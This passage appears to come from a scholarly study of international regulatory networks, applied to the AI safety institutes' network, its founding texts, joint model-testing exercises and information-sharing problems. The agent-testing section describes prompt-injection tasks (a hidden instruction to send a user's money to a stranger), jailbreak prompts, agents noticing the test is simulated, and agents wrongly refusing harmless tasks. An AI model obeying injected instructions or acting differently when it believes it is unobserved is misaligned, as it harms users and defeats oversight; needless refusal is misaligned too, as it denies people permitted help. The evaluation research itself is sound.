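The categories also overlap in practice. IOSCO began working closely with the private accounting body in 1995 and published an assessment of its standards in 2000, so regulators contributed to the private standard's success. IOSCO's own memorandum spread partly through coercion, since members that had not signed could lose their votes after 2013. A rush of late signatures could reflect that threat as easily as the growing number of partners. A fairer test would compare two networks in the same field, one of regulators and one of ministries, each promoting a similar rule.

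### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

Power matters in both the statistical tests and the case histories. Bach and Newman found that ties to powerful regulators are associated with new laws, which fits the history of the 1988 capital accord, when the Americans and the British used access to their markets to get everyone else to agree.

The findings on enforcement seem to conflict. IOSCO members were more likely to use their insider trading laws, whereas members of the Basel Committee often applied its capital rules laxly once a crisis had passed. The difference probably comes more from the problem being regulated than from the network. A prosecution for insider trading hurts a few people, and other investors welcome it. A strict capital rule costs every large bank in the country money, and those banks have time to lobby. This is largely what Verdier would predict, and the securities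 studies are weak evidence against him because none of them concerns a rule that a whole industry wanted to escape.

References to transgovernmental regulatory networks in law journals have declined since 2010, by Ahdieh's count, but regulators continued to set them up. The OECD's inventory includes 26 networks founded since then, even though it does not cover the full decade.

The statistical tests cover very few of the networks that have been counted. They deal mainly with securities regulators, whose markets produce daily prices and whose cases leave public records. Networks of environmental inspectors or medical device regulators have no equivalent of a share price to show whether cooperation is working. Regional networks make up 60% of the OECD's list, but the evidence on effects comes from global ones.

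Case studies can fill some of the gaps if they consider rival explanations. Quaglia and Spendzharova studied international rules on central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives and pay if one side defaults. They considered whether the preferences of powerful states or of the financial industry could account for the rules, and concluded that networks of regulators had an effect of their own. A single case can reveal details that a statistical model leaves out, such as who drafted a compromise, but it cannot show how often networks have such an effect.

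Zaring challenged Verdier to show that networks fail more often than treaties, but this remains mostly untested. The closest study to a direct comparison is a 2014 one by Murray Petrie, which Gill and Setyadi summarize. Petrie examined more than 100 agreements on competition policy. Agreements between governments, such as competition chapters in trade treaties, were the most common, followed by agreements between regulators alone. The formal agreements were also deeper, but Petrie defined depth as how far an agreement limits a state's freedom to make, apply and enforce its own rules. A treaty will nearly always score higher on that scale than a memorandum, even if competition authorities consult only the memorandum.

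## What the AI safety institutes have agreed and done together

The AI safety institutes founded their network on two short documents that state intentions but create no obligations. National leaders issued the first at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the institutes adopted the second, a mission statement, six months later.

### The founding documents

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The leaders of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed there on a one-page text, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared intent" to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Those steps "may include" sharing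 information about AI models "as appropriate" and exchanging tests and data sets "where appropriate".

The network appears only in the agreement's final paragraph, as a "shared ambition", with no date, list of members or secretariat. On the same day, the UK government told the press that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" the network, which overstates the text.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* describes the network as a forum for technical experts and gives it four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, best practices for testing it, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The members intend to pursue these "in line with our mandates" and to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", so an institute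 can withhold a finding without breaking this commitment. IOSCO's memorandum on sharing evidence between securities regulators isn't binding either, but it specifies which records signatories are expected to produce.

Politicians and diplomats took a large part in the launch. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network during the Seoul summit. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), and the American institute became the network's first chair. NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, houses that institute.

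The network's membership differs slightly from the Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy had been potential members because they signed the statement, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* recounts. But in September 2024 Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

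At the San Francisco meeting, the members also published a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, while noting that each member works in its own context. They still had to work out how to carry out such an assessment.

They also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and cloned voices. About $7 million came from the American, Australian and Korean governments, and the rest from foundations and an industry-backed fund. The total includes only the first year of a four-year Korean pledge. Each government planned to spend its share through its own agencies.

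### Which members can compel a company

Most of the network's members are not regulators. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the early institutes and finds that the British, American and Japanese ones have no regulatory powers. They are technical bodies that test AI systems, do research and help to write standards. They cannot force a company to let them examine an unreleased model.

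| Member | Main work | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (until 2025, AI Safety Institute) | Testing, research, international coordination | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within NIST (until 2025, AI Safety Institute) | Testing, guidelines, voluntary standards | No |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research and testing | No |
| EU AI Office | Regulation, codes of practice, testing | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |

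Singapore made an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, its AI safety institute in May 2024. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, there was too little public information to tell how closely the institute resembled the British model. It has since done more of the network's joint testing than almost any other member.

The EU AI Office is the exception because it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide documents or access to the model, and can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act postponed these powers until August 2026, a year after the network's third testing exercise, so no member could have used them to make a developer cooperate in any of the three exercises.

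The institutes partly avoided the problem by choosing models they could test without help. All the models they named in the first two exercises were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Testing a company's model before its release requires the company's agreement. The American and British institutes have run such tests together, outside the network, as in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

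The members' budgets also varied greatly. According to Araujo and colleagues, the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and around a dozen staff. Canada had set aside C$50 million.

### The pilot of November 2024

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes test the same AI model using a shared method and compare their results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in October and November 2024, with some input from the other members. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. One contained school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The third tested academic knowledge in 14 languages.

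The institutes thought the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a model this good. They used them anyway to find out whether three teams could test the same model and get the same result. At first the teams got different results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | Maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
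|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two good models. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and to their limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they dealt with these differences, the two scores were almost identical.

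The three teams deliberately ran the reading test differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions. The American F1 score, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes, was more than nine points higher than the British one. All three scores are valid, but the American one is probably closer to the best the model can do, and the British one to what it does when someone simply asks a question.

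Only the American institute ran the test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its worked examples in English for every language, which may have hurt the model's performance in the others. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

### Ten languages in February 2025

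The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, applied that conclusion. The network published a summary at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller account.

The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards, its trained refusals to help with harmful requests, work as well in other languages as in English. They took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Translating these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu produced more than 6,000 new prompts.

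Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model, the judge model, graded each answer as acceptable or not. Institutes with speakers of each language then checked the grades by hand. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. The gap from English was within about 10 to 15% for both models. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and protection of intellectual property was the strongest. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

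Mixed answers like these are hard for a judge model to grade. In six of the ten languages, its grades differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers, reaching 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Vij and colleagues consider judge models promising for a first pass but still want people to check the results. The evidence is also limited because most languages had few human reviewers and each language was tested in a single run.

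The United Kingdom led a separate strand on cybersecurity. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that France had developed for internal use, with about 130,800 attempts in total. Japan and South Korea translated material so that the institutes could compare the model's hacking skills across languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports lessons about method from this strand but no scores. This time the members had agreed on the instructions and used the same British testing software, Inspect, from the start, so they spent less time than in November working out why their results differed.

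### AI agents in July 2025

By the third exercise, companies were starting to deploy AI agents, which are language models that use software tools such as email or file search to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. The network published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

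For the first strand, the institutes assembled 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and gave the agents simulated tools. They ran the tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to do unsafely. For instance, an agent asked to post some tweets from a file had to notice that one contained a password.

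Human reviewers marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the pass rates for the two agents without naming the models behind them. Model A was the larger of the two, and its developer had not released its weights, while Model B was open-weight.

| Pass rate | Lowest language | Highest language | Average |
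|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | about 33% | about 57% | about 46% |
| Model B | about 14% | about 35% | about 23% |

The two models together had a pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly better than in the other languages overall. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer prompts, the best rates reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues cautiously take the drop as a sign that agents are harder to make safe, but note that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

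The failures behind a 40% pass rate include excessive caution and incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright, but it failed a harmless task if it refused to help or could not work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so a more capable agent could score higher without being any more careful.

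The differences between languages are also uncertain. Each model attempted each task only once per language. Even if the 156 tasks were a random sample of all such tasks, a measured pass rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 156) ≈ 0.077

That is wider than the gap between English and the average across all the languages. Translation added more noise, because a tool could fail if a name was translated in the task but not in the matching tool.

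Some agents also noticed that the situation was not real. One complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, this awareness appeared at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B. It weakens the test because an agent that thinks nothing is at stake may behave differently with a real bank account.

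The institutes had expected problems like these. They wrote that they were less interested in the results than in learning how to test agents properly. Much of what they learned concerned judge models, which would make large-scale testing much cheaper if they were reliable. On average, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. Both were usually too lenient. For example, when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classified the request as harmless.

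France tried a different judge prompt, and South Korea varied the settings and size of the models. It found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception it could not explain. It also found that temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had no significant effect on how safely the agent behaved.

In the cybersecurity strand, the United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open-source models ten attempts at each of a set of hacking tasks, then changed one setting at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model got worse at the tasks as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on the text a model could process and produce per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), led to almost no extra successes. The simulated computers had faults in 13 to 40% of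 the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

### Who took part, and who ran the tests

The report on the third exercise lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States is the only one of the ten members not listed. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues reviewed the published record of all three exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) and also concluded that the United States took no part in the third.

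Sources differ on the American role in the second exercise. Neither the full multilingual report nor the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the United States as a participant, but the network's February 2025 summary credits it with input and analysis on cybersecurity. The American institute therefore went from co-leading the pilot to playing a small part in the second exercise and none in the third, though the United States remained a member of the network throughout.

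Taking part in an exercise does not necessarily mean running any tests. Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did:

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 |
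| Canada | 2 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 |

Kenya's contribution grew. In the second exercise it checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, though there is no public record of it having its own computing power for testing. Lack of computing power may partly explain its role, but lack of money cannot fully explain the pattern, because Canada ran no models either.

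These counts depend on what the institutes chose to publish. The pilot report lists only the three leaders, so the other members may have done more than the table shows. It is also unclear from the reports whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or were content to leave that to others.

The division of labour may also have affected the quality of the results, though the evidence is only suggestive. In the third exercise, the judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya, the only African member, used scoring tools it had not designed. Adan and colleagues caution that this does not prove the division of labour caused the errors. Judge models also tend to have been trained on less text in these languages, which could explain the errors regardless of who ran the exercise.

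### A new name and a statement of consensus

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The membership stayed the same, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers and officials presented the name change as a response to the pace of AI development and a renewed focus on the science of testing.

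The San Diego discussions led to a joint statement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on. Testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and choose settings that suit the purpose. They should check their results for faults, describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures.

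Several of these points match problems from the joint exercises, such as the effect of small differences in method and weaker safeguards in languages other than English. The members had not always met the standard themselves, since they based the main results of the second exercise, and the fraud and leakage results of the third, on single runs.

The eight points cover how to test well, but not which models governments should test or what level of risk should lead a company to hold a model back. The members left open whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when resources are short, and how much to publish when the details might help someone misuse a model. They were also unsure how flexible reporting templates should be and how to test a complete AI product, as opposed to the model inside it.

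The American centre gave its own account of the same statement in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It said that it takes part in the network to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions. It also said that the emerging consensus reflected much of its own work, including a draft guide to automated testing that it had recently released for public comment. British officials had explained the network's purpose in terms of public trust and the adoption of AI, but both governments endorsed the same eight points.

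### The guidance of July 2026

In February the British institute promised more detailed guidance later in the year. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed it in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators, organizations that test AI models for businesses and governments but did not build the models. The network's members hope that many new evaluators will emerge.

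The guidance follows the order in which these evaluators would carry out a test. First they define what they want to measure and choose existing benchmarks that measure it. Next they decide how to put the questions to the model, then run the test, keep records and look for errors. If they use a judge model, they should compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample, a check that the two exercises of 2025 had shown to be necessary.

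The guidance also addresses the disagreement in the pilot over how to read scores. The members recommend that evaluators score every model's answers in the same way, but allow the instructions to vary with the purpose of the test. To learn the most a model can do, an evaluator should keep improving the instructions and record each change, as the American team had in effect tried to do. An evaluator should imitate ordinary use to learn how the model will perform for ordinary customers.

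The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade, mainly those of what a model can do. The members left out deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests that need expert graders, and studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way or how much it helps a person carry out a task. They also left out agents, apart from noting that many of the practices apply to them, although the network's largest exercise, a year earlier, had been about agents. The guidance also does not explain how to interpret results, although the members had aimed to develop a common approach to this in their 2024 mission statement.

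Much of the content builds on the American draft, NIST AI 800-2. The members call it the most notable of their sources and repeatedly refer readers to it for more detail. They also took from it the three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. NIST had not yet issued a final version, so the network's first guidance rests partly on a text that one member could still change. The members also drew on other work, including British and Singaporean testing software and Singapore's guide for companies.

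Individual institutes took up some of the questions left open in February. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes their papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI products. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test would inform, and to start with quick tests. Each institute published under its own name, so these papers are not agreed positions of the network.

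The members said they would next work on further best practices, particularly for agents. In November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed a Paris Declaration on AI safety, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). National leaders and company executives signed it, not the institutes. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth joint testing exercise by October 2026, fifteen months after the third.

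## How well the theory explains the AI institutes

Scholars developed the theory of networks by studying regulators who had laws to enforce and, often, decades of contact with each other. Most AI institutes had neither when they began working together in 2024. They are a good test of the theory because nobody could have adjusted it to fit them.

### Does it count as a network?

The institutes deal with each other directly, and no treaty created their arrangement, so they meet the main conditions of a definition based on form. They fall short on another condition because most of them do not regulate anything. Slaughter's definition requires "like government units", but the institutes are alike mainly in what they do. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that the American institute sat within a standards agency, the South Korean one within a state-funded electronics research institute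 and the Singaporean one within a university.

The network was barely a standing arrangement at first. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than an entity in its own right, with no procedure for admitting members or making decisions. Its members have since met repeatedly, named a coordinator and published joint guidance, so it now seems fair to call the arrangement a standing one.

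Keohane and Nye's 1974 definition, which excludes dealings that cabinets or chief executives control or closely guide, fits the institutes' technical work much better than the politics around it. The network's launch falls outside the definition because heads of government agreed on the network in Seoul, and the American secretaries of commerce and state announced who would belong to it. Most of the later work fits, since cabinets are unlikely to have told the institutes how to pick the final answer out of a model's reasoning or how to grade a partial refusal in Telugu.

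Risse-Kappen's stricter test requires at least one institute to pursue an agenda of its own. The network fails this test for now, because nothing on the public record shows an institute doing so. The American institute has said openly that it promotes American interests in the network, and its part in the joint exercises shrank after a new president took office in January 2025. An institute with its own agenda might have tried to keep its place. This evidence is weak, however, because quarrels between an institute and its minister would probably stay private.

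### Why it formed

If the functional explanation is right, a network should appear soon after a technology outgrows national oversight. The timing fits, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Britain held the Bletchley summit a year later, and the network first met a year after that. Governments also had a practical motive to cooperate, because people in Nairobi can use a new Californian model almost as soon as people in San Francisco can, and few governments had staff who could test it. By CSIS's count, the more established institutes employed only 20 to 30 people each, so they had reason to divide up the work.

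The theory explains the network's membership less well. If governments had chosen members by need alone, they would have wanted every country with advanced AI developers. They left out China, which had several, and included Kenya, which had none.

The agency-interest explanation does not fit the timing of the AI institutes' network. Under that explanation, officials build a network for agencies that already exist, but most of the institutes were only months old when the network first met. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute, so in their case the network came before any agency whose interests could explain it.

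Having foreign counterparts may still have helped an institute at home. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter urging Congress to give the American institute a basis in law, arguing in part that other nations were setting up their own. Officials want this kind of standing, according to the explanation, but the companies could have made the same argument even if the institutes had never met.

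Most AI institutes impose no rules, so they cannot face Singer's dilemma. The EU AI Office does enforce rules, but Singer's argument depends on domestic firms complaining to their own legislature, and nearly all the developers for whom the Office was drafting codes of practice in 2024 were American. The domestic-pressure explanation therefore fails, at least until more governments regulate advanced AI.

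The power explanation does better on membership and content. The United States announced the network, hosted its first meeting and helped choose its tenth member, and the guidance of July 2026 builds on an American draft. CSIS, in a report that Microsoft helped to fund, described two reasons for Washington to lead. The network would shape safety practices that mostly affect American companies, and American officials would meet with the EU AI Office while it decided what to require of those companies.

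However, Singapore and Britain continued the exercises after the Americans stopped taking part, which suggests that American power wasn't what held the network together. The functional explanation accounts best for why governments wanted a network, but power better explains whom they let in.

### What it does, and on whose authority

The institutes fit Slaughter's definition of an information network fairly well. They compare test results, work out why their scores differ and publish what they have learned. They do not help each other enforce national law, because most of them have no laws to enforce.

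It is harder to say whether the 2026 guidance moves them towards harmonization. The guidance aligns only the methods of people who test models, not national rules, and testers are free to ignore it. It could still become part of law. CSIS expected that the EU AI Office might draw on the network's work in its codes of practice, if that work was mature enough. A company might then have to follow a method that the institutes had agreed on as voluntary advice. But the EU's AI Act set a deadline of May 2025 for the codes, 14 months before the guidance appeared, so any influence would have to come through later revisions.

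Adan and colleagues had suggested a more ambitious subject, the safety frameworks that AI companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish. These documents set out which precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. The institutes could have agreed on what a good framework contains and how to check that a company follows it. Adan and colleagues would have left one question to politicians, how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence. The institutes have also left that question alone, but their joint texts of 2026 are about testing and do not specify what a framework should contain.

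Members of the Basel Committee can write its standards into law, but among the AI institutes only the EU AI Office has comparable powers. The rest need companies' consent. Adan and colleagues think companies share information with the American and British governments partly because they are based in those countries and feel pressure from them. The network as a whole has no such influence over companies, so one that gives the British institute early access to a model has no particular reason to give Kenya's institute the same access.

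For this reason they advised the members not to seek early access as a group. Group access would include institutes with weaker computer security and governments that may see each other as rivals, and companies would probably prefer to choose who sees their models. So the theory's claim that a network has only the authority its members bring also holds here, and these members bring very little.

CSIS saw another possible source of influence in car safety ratings. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests new cars and awards up to five stars, and manufacturers advertise good ratings. AI companies might also want to tell customers that a model had passed an institute's tests. But the comparison overstates the institutes' power, because the car safety agency can also set binding standards and order recalls. It can also buy the cars it tests from dealers, while an institute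 cannot buy a model that its developer has not released.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes that the institutes recognize each other's evaluations. A developer whose model had passed in Singapore would not have to repeat the test in London or Tokyo, which would give companies a reason to cooperate. Mutual recognition would also require each institute to trust the others' scores. Because scores in the 2024 pilot did not match, the institutes have to make their tests comparable first.

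### What the institutes can tell each other

Verdier's argument implies that the institutes will agree easily on methods that everyone gains by sharing, and will hold back wherever a member could lose by being open. Testing this requires knowing which information is risky to share. Thurnherr worked this out for the British and American institutes, which have the closest contact with leading developers, in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025).

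Before sharing information, an institute would ask whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or endanger national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share by default. If either is clearly yes, it should keep the information from the network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. Otherwise, it should decide case by case.

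| Thurnherr's category | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons from setting up an institute, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Unfinished research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results or model access before release, model weights, cyberattacks on AI companies | Keep from the network, perhaps share with an ally |

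Standards and software pose a coordination problem. If two institutes score a test the same way, both can use the results, and neither gains by secretly scoring it differently. There is also a mild distributive problem, because one member's draft or software has to become the common one. The members used an American draft for the guidance and British software for some of the exercises, apparently with little dispute.

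Thurnherr puts detailed test methods in the middle category because they can be misused. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers have to get the most dangerous answers they can from it. Anyone who obtained their instructions could use them to get the same answers. The tests that matter most for safety may therefore be the hardest to share.

Unpublished findings about a company's model raise an enforcement problem. An institute that receives them in confidence could pass them to its own country's developers, and the institute that supplied them might never find out. An institute could also withhold findings, because members promised to share results only "as appropriate" and the others wouldn't know that anything was missing. In the example of two regulators, cooperation lasts only if breaches are discovered soon enough, and breaches of these kinds might never be.

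The number of recipients makes this worse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each institute has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret, independently of the others. If the British institute tells one ally, the risk is 2%. If it tells all nine other members, the risk is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%, and it would have nine suspects instead of one.

The two best-informed institutes may also not want an agreement. They would give away far more information than they received, and a company that learned of the sharing might stop cooperating with them. Thurnherr lists real benefits for them, such as trust, more research partners and fewer conflicting demands on their companies, but they could get much of this by sharing only low-risk information. To get the higher-risk information, the other members would have to offer something in return, and an institute that only tests models has little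 to offer.

The record matches these expectations closely. The network has published methods, and its exercises mostly tested models that anyone can download. The American and British institutes tested unreleased models together outside the network. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that was first announced in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for regular exchanges on what advanced models can do and for work on standards that each country could recognize. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing. They will share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

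All of those countries except New Zealand belong to the AI institutes' network. Britain and Canada have chosen an older, smaller group, in which they already trust each other, for their most sensitive reports. This means the network will not pool everything the institutes know, as Verdier's theory predicts.

### Proposals for a firmer structure

Several groups proposed designs for a stronger network around the time of its first meeting. Adan and colleagues, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members and could vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, could join working groups but not vote. Observers, including companies and universities, would contribute to particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent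 staff from the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and rotating staff from the others.

CSIS described the existing arrangement as consensus by default, which encourages goodwill but makes collective action difficult. It wanted members eventually to have influence in proportion to the money, time and expertise they contributed. New members would first have to show that they had something to contribute.

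*Safer together* concentrates on where to put a secretariat and compares three options:

| Secretariat | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members | No country dominates | Priorities shift and experience gets lost at each handover |
| Stays in one country | Stability | Other members may suspect bias |
| Sits within the UN or OECD | Wider legitimacy and steadier funding | Slower decisions and less attention to the most advanced AI |

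An Oxford workshop produced a list of questions and trade-offs instead of a single design. In *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report that participants discussed how institutes should handle classified material and the idea that regional institutes could represent countries that cannot afford their own.

Tiers would ease the problem of sensitive information, because only core members would see all of it. They would also formalize the inequality that Toope objected to in other networks. A country without an institute could not vote on how to test models that its citizens use. Slaughter's principle of global deliberative equality would allow the entry test, but it is hard to reconcile with giving the biggest contributors the most say.

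As far as the public record shows, the members have no formal tiers, entry test or joint budget. The network still had the same ten members when they renamed it. The United States chaired it first and Britain later became coordinator, which resembles a rotating secretariat, although the role changed hands only once. An informal hierarchy developed anyway, since only Singapore and Britain ran models in every exercise.

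CSIS gave more modest advice, which fared better. It recommended that the members meet about every six months, start with a few feasible projects and work towards a common approach to testing. They did roughly that, though they may well have done so without anyone's advice.

### China's absence

Adan and colleagues found no official national AI safety institute in China in 2024, but several Chinese bodies did similar work. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank within the industry ministry, tested models on its own platform. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab had built a benchmark that included questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it has remained outside the network.

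There were ways to include China without telling it everything. Adan and colleagues suggested making it an associate member, or admitting particular Chinese institutions or scientists as observers. Britain had invited Chinese officials to some meetings at Bletchley but not others. *Safer together* also recommended contact with an AI cooperation centre that China runs with the BRICS group of emerging economies.

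Fear of leaks is a good reason to keep unreleased models from a rival, but it does not explain why the members would leave China out of everything. Much of their joint work falls into Thurnherr's lowest-risk category, and they publish the results, so Chinese scientists can read the July 2026 guidance. Excluding China protects few secrets, and the members lose what it could contribute. The American government's rivalry with China explains the exclusion better than any technical need does.

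The Basel Committee also began without China and admitted it only after the 2008 crisis. The network theory is compatible with a group admitting more members later, but it explains less about when that happens.

### Leaders look for something stronger

If Raustiala was right that networks complement treaties, the institutes' work should make a formal agreement easier to reach. By the autumn of 2026 some governments wanted one. On 21 September the leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). One more country had joined by the next day, when Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

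The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

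They did not name the institutes' network, and they were asking for things it cannot provide, including verification, which Verdier said networks lack. A verifying institution would still need agreed tests and agreed ways of reading the results, and the institutes have been working on the tests. The call supports Raustiala in that limited sense, although a request to "explore" an institution is much weaker than a treaty.

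The Paris Declaration of 9 November gives the institutes a definite but small role. Its signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks. They recognized that the network can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them, which does not cross Thurnherr's line.

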